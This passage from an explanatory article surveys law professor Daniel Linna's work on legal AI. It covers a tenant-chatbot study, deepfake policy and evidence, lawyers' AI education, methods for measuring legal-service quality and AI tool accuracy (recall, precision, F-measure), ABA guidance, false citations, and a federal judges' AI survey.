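The clearest result was that participants who used either chatbot reported much less mental effort than those who read the FAQs (scores of around 8 compared with 11). Empathetic wording made no significant difference to effort. The researchers also say that empathy made the chatbot more helpful. The averages were consistent with this, but the difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis. A second analysis found an effect, but it disappeared once the researchers allowed for the possibility that anger changed it.

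The results also call for caution because the participants were only imagining a dispute, and because the paper contradicts itself about which groups used which chatbot and which read the angry story. The contradiction is presumably a writing error, but the direction of the trust result depends on which version is correct.

Trust is also an odd measure of success for legal help, because a tenant who trusts bad advice is worse off than one who doubts it. The participants took a quiz on what they had learned, which is closer to the kind of result Linna usually asks for, but the researchers used the scores mainly to adjust the ratings for how well each person had understood the material.

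### Deepfakes

Linna's work on deepfakes, which are realistic fake video, audio or images made with AI, is more about policy. *Government Use of Deepfakes*, which he wrote with Byman and Subrahmanian, considers whether democratic governments should ever use them in foreign policy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published the report in March 2024. It proposes that officials weigh seven factors, including how well the deepfake would work, who would see it, and whether anyone could trace it back to the government. The report generally advises against using deepfakes because discovery would damage a democracy's credibility, but it allows for rare exceptions.

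Linna has also worked on how courts should handle evidence that may be fake. The risks are that a jury will believe fabricated evidence or that a party will dismiss genuine evidence as fake. He and his co-authors proposed that judges hold a hearing well before trial and consider both whether the evidence is more likely than not to be real and how much harm it would do if it turned out to be fake.

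### How lawyers should learn about AI

Linna thinks every lawyer needs a "functional" understanding of AI, meaning they should know what the parts of a system do but don't need to be able to build one. In *Practice Makes Perfect for Generative AI* (Warren, 2024), he gave the example of a client who lets a firm train a system on its contracts, on condition that nothing in them appears in another client's output. A lawyer who doesn't know how AI systems use training data can't assess that risk or question the vendor about it. He compared firms that planned to wait and buy the best tools later to a golfer who never practices, buys good clubs and enters the Tour.

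In the 2026 podcast, Linna roughly estimated that ten hours of studying this would put a lawyer ahead of 90% of the profession, which suggests he thinks most lawyers know little about it. He has long advised lawyers to learn "some" programming, and he now counts writing instructions for AI models as a large part of that.

Steve Poor, the podcast's host, said that generative AI is "something you learn by using," and that people begin to understand these tools only when they use them and start treating them like a colleague or a paralegal. Linna pushed back "a tiny bit." He agreed that practice was essential, and suggested starting with something harmless like planning a vacation. But he thought there was also structured knowledge to teach, and that lawyers were too quick to assume they could figure out other people's fields on their own. Poor agreed that people need some grounding first, and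 said they could then build on it through experience.

By the end the two nearly agreed. Linna has the better argument on subjects like the client's contracts, because a lawyer could use a tool every day for a year without finding out what the vendor does with the data. A student project from the Innovation Lab also gives him some support. According to Northwestern Engineering's *CS+Law Innovation Lab Teams Demo Client-Focused Technology Solutions*, a team that tested ChatGPT on legal questions found that the phrasing of its prompts significantly affected the quality of the answers. A casual user who tried only one phrasing might never notice. Poor's view seems stronger for judging which tasks a tool does well, since the answer changes with each new model and a course could be out of date within months.

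At Northwestern, Linna has taught Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning and a course on the law of AI and robotics, according to ABA TECHSHOW. He also teaches law to computer science students. He is building a moot court program that takes a student's brief and generates questions in the style of a particular judge, based on that judge's past opinions.

Linna told Seyfarth that law schools still have a long way to go. More of his students now arrive with experience as machine learning engineers. But they still hear that law is different, as he did twenty years earlier, and some become skeptical of the technology.

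Linna is writing a textbook on AI and legal reasoning with April Dawson, a law professor. They want to make courses on the subject easier to teach and to show junior professors that they can earn tenure with research in this area. The second aim may matter more, because professors tend to work on what their schools reward, and Linna's own post is on the teaching track.

Linna also trains judges. He has often taught in Illinois's regular program for them and has spoken to judges elsewhere, including in a webinar for the National Association of Women Judges. The Illinois sessions touch on deepfakes but are mostly about how litigants and judges use AI. He noticed that lawyers and judges are more comfortable discussing the law of AI than how AI might do their work.

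Linna was vice chair and later chair of the Legal Analytics Committee in the American Bar Association's Business Law Section. The committee, which Warren Agin led the effort to start, ran programs on subjects such as the difference between statistics, machine learning and generative AI. Before ChatGPT, lawyers could find little of this elsewhere. Now committees on contracts or mergers run their own AI programs, and Linna, who is no longer chair, said the Legal Analytics Committee was still working out its role. He suggested it could teach lawyers the technology in more depth than those programs do. He sees law schools facing a similar choice, between separate courses on AI and some AI in every course.

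## His case for testing legal AI, and the objections

Linna made his main argument about measuring legal work in a book chapter and a magazine article. In the chapter, *Evaluating Legal Services* (Linna, 2020), he asked how to tell which of two proposed contracts for a deal is better, and whether the answer would change if software had drafted one. He thought lawyers had no agreed way to decide. He wrote that medicine had long since turned to evidence about what works, while law still relied on lawyers' "untested, loosely conceived" standards.

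His remedy was a "quality movement" in law, with standard ways of doing routine work, error detection, peer review, performance measurement and continuous improvement. Much of this was the lean thinking he had taught at Michigan State, but he now had a new reason for it in AI. A developer who wants software to draft good contracts needs good contracts to train it on and a way to score the drafts. If lawyers can't say what makes a contract good, the developer has neither, and nobody can tell whether the software is better or worse than a lawyer.

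Linna's chapter summarized several models for measuring legal services. Semple (2018), in *Measuring Legal Service Value*, separated measures of inputs, internal processes and outputs. For a hypothetical clinic that defends tenants, an input measure would be where its lawyers studied, a process measure would be how often a second lawyer checks a filing, and an output measure would be how many tenants keep their homes. Semple warned that bad measurement can be dangerous. The clinic could, for instance, raise its output score by turning away tenants with weak cases. A fair comparison between two clinics, or between a clinic and a chatbot, would have to account for how hard the cases were.

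### Law as a craft

Steve Poor raised the usual objection on the Seyfarth podcast in February 2026. He said lawyers think of much of their work as art, and asked how anyone could quantify the style and presentation of a brief when the practice is so individual. Poor had some doubts about the lawyers' view himself. He remembered that when his firm first automated its documents, there was a "brutal" argument over where certain clauses should go in a lease.

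Linna conceded that quality depends on the setting and on what the client wants, but he said some flaws count as defects for everyone. He mentioned a California study in which some of the state's best firms had misspelled the names of cases and judges. Other researchers had found that a surprising number of contracts lacked a choice-of-law clause, which says whose law governs the contract. Most lawyers would call that clause important. He also suspected that when five litigators at one firm do the same task in five ways, some of the difference is error.

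This reply works well for mistakes but less well for a persuasive brief. A firm could still have several experienced lawyers each rank the same ten briefs without knowing who wrote them. If the rankings agreed, the firm could measure quality without first defining it. If they didn't, its partners would have reason to trust their own judgments of quality less.

Agin (2021), in *Using Standard Measures to Evaluate the Quality of Legal Services*, called the chapter required reading for the profession and said it had shown that the legal industry would inevitably come to measure results. Agin had worked with Linna on the bar association's analytics committee, so this praise is weak evidence of how other lawyers received the chapter. Five years later, Linna told Poor that the work was "moving forward slowly."

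### Document review as the model

Linna (2021) turned from legal work in general to AI tools in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Legal Services*, an article in a magazine of the engineers' association IEEE. He argued that the first question about any AI tool for legal work should be whether it is safe and effective. An effectiveness evaluation tests whether a tool does a legal task well enough, compared with how people do it.

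He thought these tests would also expose many problems that people usually discuss as ethical issues. The Gender Shades study, for example, revealed bias in facial analysis software by measuring how well it worked on different groups of people. He accepted that a good score doesn't settle every question, since people may welcome accurate facial analysis as an aid for the blind and still object to it for government surveillance.

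His model case was technology-assisted review, the document-sorting software he knew from his years in litigation. Lawyers were skeptical of it at first. In 2006 the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology began studying how well such tools worked. It measured recall, the share of relevant documents that a tool finds, and precision, the share of the documents it picks out that are relevant.

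Suppose a lawsuit involves 10,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant. A tool picks out 900, and 720 of those are relevant. Its recall is 72% (720 of 1,000) and its precision is 80% (720 of 900). It also classified about 95% of all the documents correctly, but this figure is not very informative here, because a tool that picked out nothing would still score 90% by being right about the 9,000 irrelevant documents.

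Researchers Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack later found that certain systems did better than people reading every document. Linna concluded from this that the software only had to beat human review, which is imperfect, since two reviewers agree at most about 70% of the time on which documents are relevant. Judges in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia approved its use, and clients pressed their lawyers to adopt it because it saved money.

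This history supports Linna's claim that testing can win acceptance for a tool, but it doesn't show that lawyers make a habit of testing. Linna acknowledged that lawyers still did not routinely evaluate these tools or agree on what a reasonable process looked like, and that Grossman and Cormack had found some of the methods in use ineffective. Once courts accepted the technique in general, a lawyer presumably had less reason to prove that a particular product worked.

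Money also mattered a great deal. Even an ordinary business dispute can involve millions of pages, and a company that pays people to read them has a strong reason to find out whether software can do it. But a tenant facing eviction can't pay for a study of which chatbot gives the best advice.

### Harder tasks to test

Document review is easier to test than most legal work because it is what Linna called a closed system. Testers have every document, they can define relevance for the case, and people can review the same set. For most other tasks, nobody has the full range of examples. A tool that answers tenants' questions will get questions about leases and disputes that its testers never saw.

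*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) similarly distinguishes between processing information, predicting the future, and tasks that need creativity, reasoning or judgment. Some of these uses are relatively easy to evaluate, but the easiest may also matter least. A tool that sorts texts by area of law, for example, would change the profession much less than one that could prepare court filings.

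Finding clauses in contracts falls somewhere in between, because in theory a clause either is or isn't a choice-of-law clause. Linna cited a 2019 study by QuisLex, a legal services company, that tested ten AI tools on this kind of work and compared them with an untrained person. QuisLex also tested four tools after customizing them with further training.

| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | F-measure | Accuracy |
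|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained person | 65% | 99% | 78% | 79% |
| AI tools as sold | 58–79% | 84–99% | 72–81% | 29–80% |
| Four AI tools after custom training | 35–96% | 47–100% | 41–98% | 35–97% |

The F-measure combines recall and precision into one number, twice their product divided by their sum. The person's score is therefore 2 × 0.65 × 0.99 ÷ (0.65 + 0.99), or about 78%. An ordinary average would give 82%. The F-measure is lower because it gives more weight to the weaker score, so a tool with poor recall can't get a high score through excellent precision alone.

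It still treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, but clients often don't, so a buyer needs both of the original numbers. If a company's contracts contained 100 clauses that let suppliers cancel after a merger, a reviewer with the untrained person's recall would miss 35 of them. The company would probably prefer a tool that found 95 and also flagged 30 irrelevant clauses, since a lawyer could discard those in an hour.

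The wide range after custom training is the best evidence for Linna's position. Some of the customized tools were nearly perfect, while others found barely a third of what they were meant to find, and a lawyer could not have told them apart without a test. But QuisLex didn't name the products, so its results could not help anyone choose one. It also said little about the person, except that the review was entry-level.

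Linna was more critical of a 2018 study by LawGeex, which sold contract-review software. LawGeex reported that its tool was 94% accurate at identifying clauses in five non-disclosure agreements, compared with an average of 85% for 20 lawyers. LawGeex had picked the lawyers itself, told them to set aside what they knew and apply its definitions, and published accuracy but not recall or precision. Linna still thought others could use the general design.

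### Soft law and lawyers' duties

Linna proposed using "soft law" to get lawyers to run such tests. Soft law consists of standards, codes and guidelines that set expectations but are not directly enforced by governments. Technology changes faster than legislation, but a professional body or group of academics can revise a checklist in months.

He acknowledged that soft law is often vague, that good actors may comply while bad ones ignore it, and that organizations can endorse principles without changing what they do. Effectiveness is easier to define precisely than most AI principles, because a standard can require recall above a stated level on representative documents, while transparency is much harder to measure.

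His answer to the problem of enforcement was to attach the standards to duties that lawyers already have under their rules of professional conduct:

- **Competence:** lawyers must keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. By August 2020, 38 American jurisdictions had adopted this wording, but regulators had said little about what it required for AI.
- **Supervision:** partners must make sure that the people and tools assisting them meet professional standards.
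- **Fees:** a client could argue that a bill was unreasonable because the lawyer had avoided a tool that would have done the work better and faster.
- **Malpractice:** a court could treat an accepted testing standard as evidence of reasonable care.

The threat of malpractice suits puts less pressure on lawyers to test their AI tools than it might seem to. Courts generally ask whether a lawyer showed the skill that lawyers ordinarily have, so if hardly any lawyers test their tools, one who doesn't has still shown ordinary skill. Linna expected standards to raise the level of ordinary care, but some other pressure would have to change lawyers' habits first.

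Corporate clients seem the most likely to ask for test results, since they already tell their law firms who may work on a case and where to keep the data. Linna suggested that funders could do the same, particularly the Legal Services Corporation, whose criteria for legal aid programs already include effectiveness. Malpractice insurers could offer discounts for testing.

These pressures have less effect on a company that sells an AI legal adviser directly to the public, because it may employ no practicing lawyers and have no corporate clients. Yet its customers are often the people Linna most wants to help. He pointed to Utah, which had set up a "sandbox" where the state evaluates new kinds of legal service. A regulator of that kind could require tests from everyone, but that would be closer to ordinary regulation than to soft law.

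### The bar association's guidelines

Lawyers largely regulate themselves, and Linna thought they were unlikely to write rules that would speed up technology they saw as a threat to their livelihood. He also warned that bar associations might use AI guidelines to shut out competitors. He proposed that academics and nonprofits develop standards and watch how the associations used them.

In August 2019 the American Bar Association's House of Delegates, which sets the association's policy, urged courts and lawyers to address the ethical and legal issues that AI raises. Linna joined a working group that then drafted guidelines. Under the draft, lawyers and courts should investigate whether an AI tool was fit for its purpose, rely only on tools that someone had adequately tested for bias, and require the tools' operators to provide the supporting evidence.

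People outside the group decided not to present the draft to the House of Delegates and asked for a white paper instead. The white paper had not appeared when Linna described the episode in September 2020. He didn't give the reasons for the decision, so the episode is only modest evidence that the bar resists testing.

The association took a step in this direction in July 2024, when its ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The opinion applies lawyers' existing duties, including those on competence, supervision and fees, to the new tools, much as Linna had suggested. In one example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts need not check every summary if the lawyer has tested the tool on a smaller set and found it accurate.

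That is a small effectiveness evaluation, but the opinion sets no sample size or acceptable error rate. A lawyer who checked 20 summaries and found no mistakes could still have a tool that gets about one in seven wrong (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The opinion also includes no comparison with how often a junior lawyer would have made a mistake, which Linna considers essential.

### Tests of newer tools

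Researchers and companies have run more of the tests Linna asked for since chatbots became common. A Stanford team reported in 2024 that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time. Linna told Poor that some criticisms of the study were reasonable but that lawyers could learn from it where such systems fail.

In February 2025, Vals AI, a testing company, compared legal AI products with lawyers on seven tasks. The AI products did better on four, which mostly involved finding and summarizing information in documents, while the lawyers did better at marking up contracts and at research in company filings. In a second report that October, every AI product tested beat the lawyers on legal research questions. Vendors chose whether to take part, so these results may overstate how well legal AI products perform in general.

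Academic tests have a different weakness. In *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models*, Kelsall, Tan and colleagues (2025) examined 140 papers on language models in law and concluded that researchers often overlooked the professional settings where people would use them. For example, nearly all the studies of predicting judgments had the model choose from labels such as guilty or not guilty. Only a quarter included a reasoning task, although a lawyer would need reasons to advise a client. Some researchers also scored long written answers by simple accuracy, which Kelsall and colleagues considered unsuitable for such answers.

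The shortage of tests that Linna described in 2021 has eased, but agreement on what to test for still lags. The students who worked with Thomson Reuters in his Innovation Lab in 2026 had the same trouble.

### False citations and judges' own use

AI systems sometimes invent cases, and people cite them in court filings. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* counted more than 350 American instances involving people without lawyers and more than 200 involving legal professionals. Some judges have responded by ordering anyone who uses AI in a filing to disclose it. Linna doubts this helps, because people who file invented cases are unlikely to have read the judge's standing orders. He would rather courts use software to check whether cited cases exist.

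He is probably right, but his reasoning also applies to his own proposal. A lawyer who doesn't look up a case before citing it won't run an effectiveness evaluation just because a guideline recommends it. Software at the courthouse works whether or not the lawyer cooperates.

Linna also objects to calling these errors lazy lawyering. He told Poor that Toyota rewards workers for stopping the assembly line when they see a defect, whereas the legal profession blames the individual and leaves the process unchanged.

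For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Of those, about 62% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, mostly for legal research, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. About 20% formally prohibited AI in their chambers, a third permitted it, and 24% had no official policy. Almost half said court administrators had provided no AI training.

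In Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), Linna said that, as far as the team knew, this was the first such study based on a random sample. Random sampling is a strength, but the judges chose whether to respond. Chance alone could move the 62% figure by about nine points either way. If none of the 390 judges who didn't reply used AI, the share for the whole sample would be only 14%. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the estimate depends on those judges being similar to the ones who answered. Only six appeals judges replied, and Jaitley and colleagues advise treating their answers as anecdotal.

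The survey measures how often judges use AI, not whether it improves their work. On the podcast, Linna discussed Judge Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, who asked ChatGPT whether "landscaping" could include a trampoline and later asked about the phrase "physically restrained." Newsom got different answers when he repeated a question but said this did not greatly trouble him. Linna praised Newsom's openness but saw the episode as an example of the risks.

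He worries more about state judges, who hear most American cases and sometimes have almost no staff. He contrasted their courts with one in Shenzhen, China, where 12 judges left the bench for a year to help a technology company build a language model. A judge decides the case, the model drafts the opinion, and the judge revises it. Linna had never heard of an American project on that scale and said legislatures and large foundations would have to pay for one.

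The need may grow as AI helps more people bring claims. After an event where Linna spoke, Northwestern Buffett, the university's institute for global affairs, noted that AI helps some people without lawyers write clearer filings, which helps judges understand what they want. Linna thinks more claims are good if the courts are ready for them. But by his own standard, the Shenzhen model does not yet justify the spending, because he gave no evidence that its drafts made judges' decisions faster or better.

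### Forecasts and wider risks

In the same episode, which Seyfarth released on February 4, 2026, Linna told lawyers to be skeptical of Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than every human the next year. He thought anyone with a functional understanding of the technology would see that it did certain things very well but was "not quite there." He allowed that a sudden breakthrough was possible.

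The forecast runs to 2027, so it is too early to call it wrong, and AI has advanced quickly since he spoke. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in May 2026 that an OpenAI model had disproved a geometry conjecture posed by mathematician Paul Erdős in 1946. By December, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. His doubt therefore looks less justified than it did in February, at least for work with results that someone can check. Lawyers can't verify a brief the way a computer can verify a proof line by line, so it is harder to say how close these systems are to the best litigators.

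Linna does not appear to have written about whether advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. In a 2019 talk, *The Future of Law and Computational Technologies*, he said that AI brings risks as well as opportunities, but he approached both through law and computing. His work on deepfakes comes closest to these larger concerns, since it covers foreign policy and, in *Deepfakes in Court* (Dalal, Gao and colleagues, 2025), national security trials.
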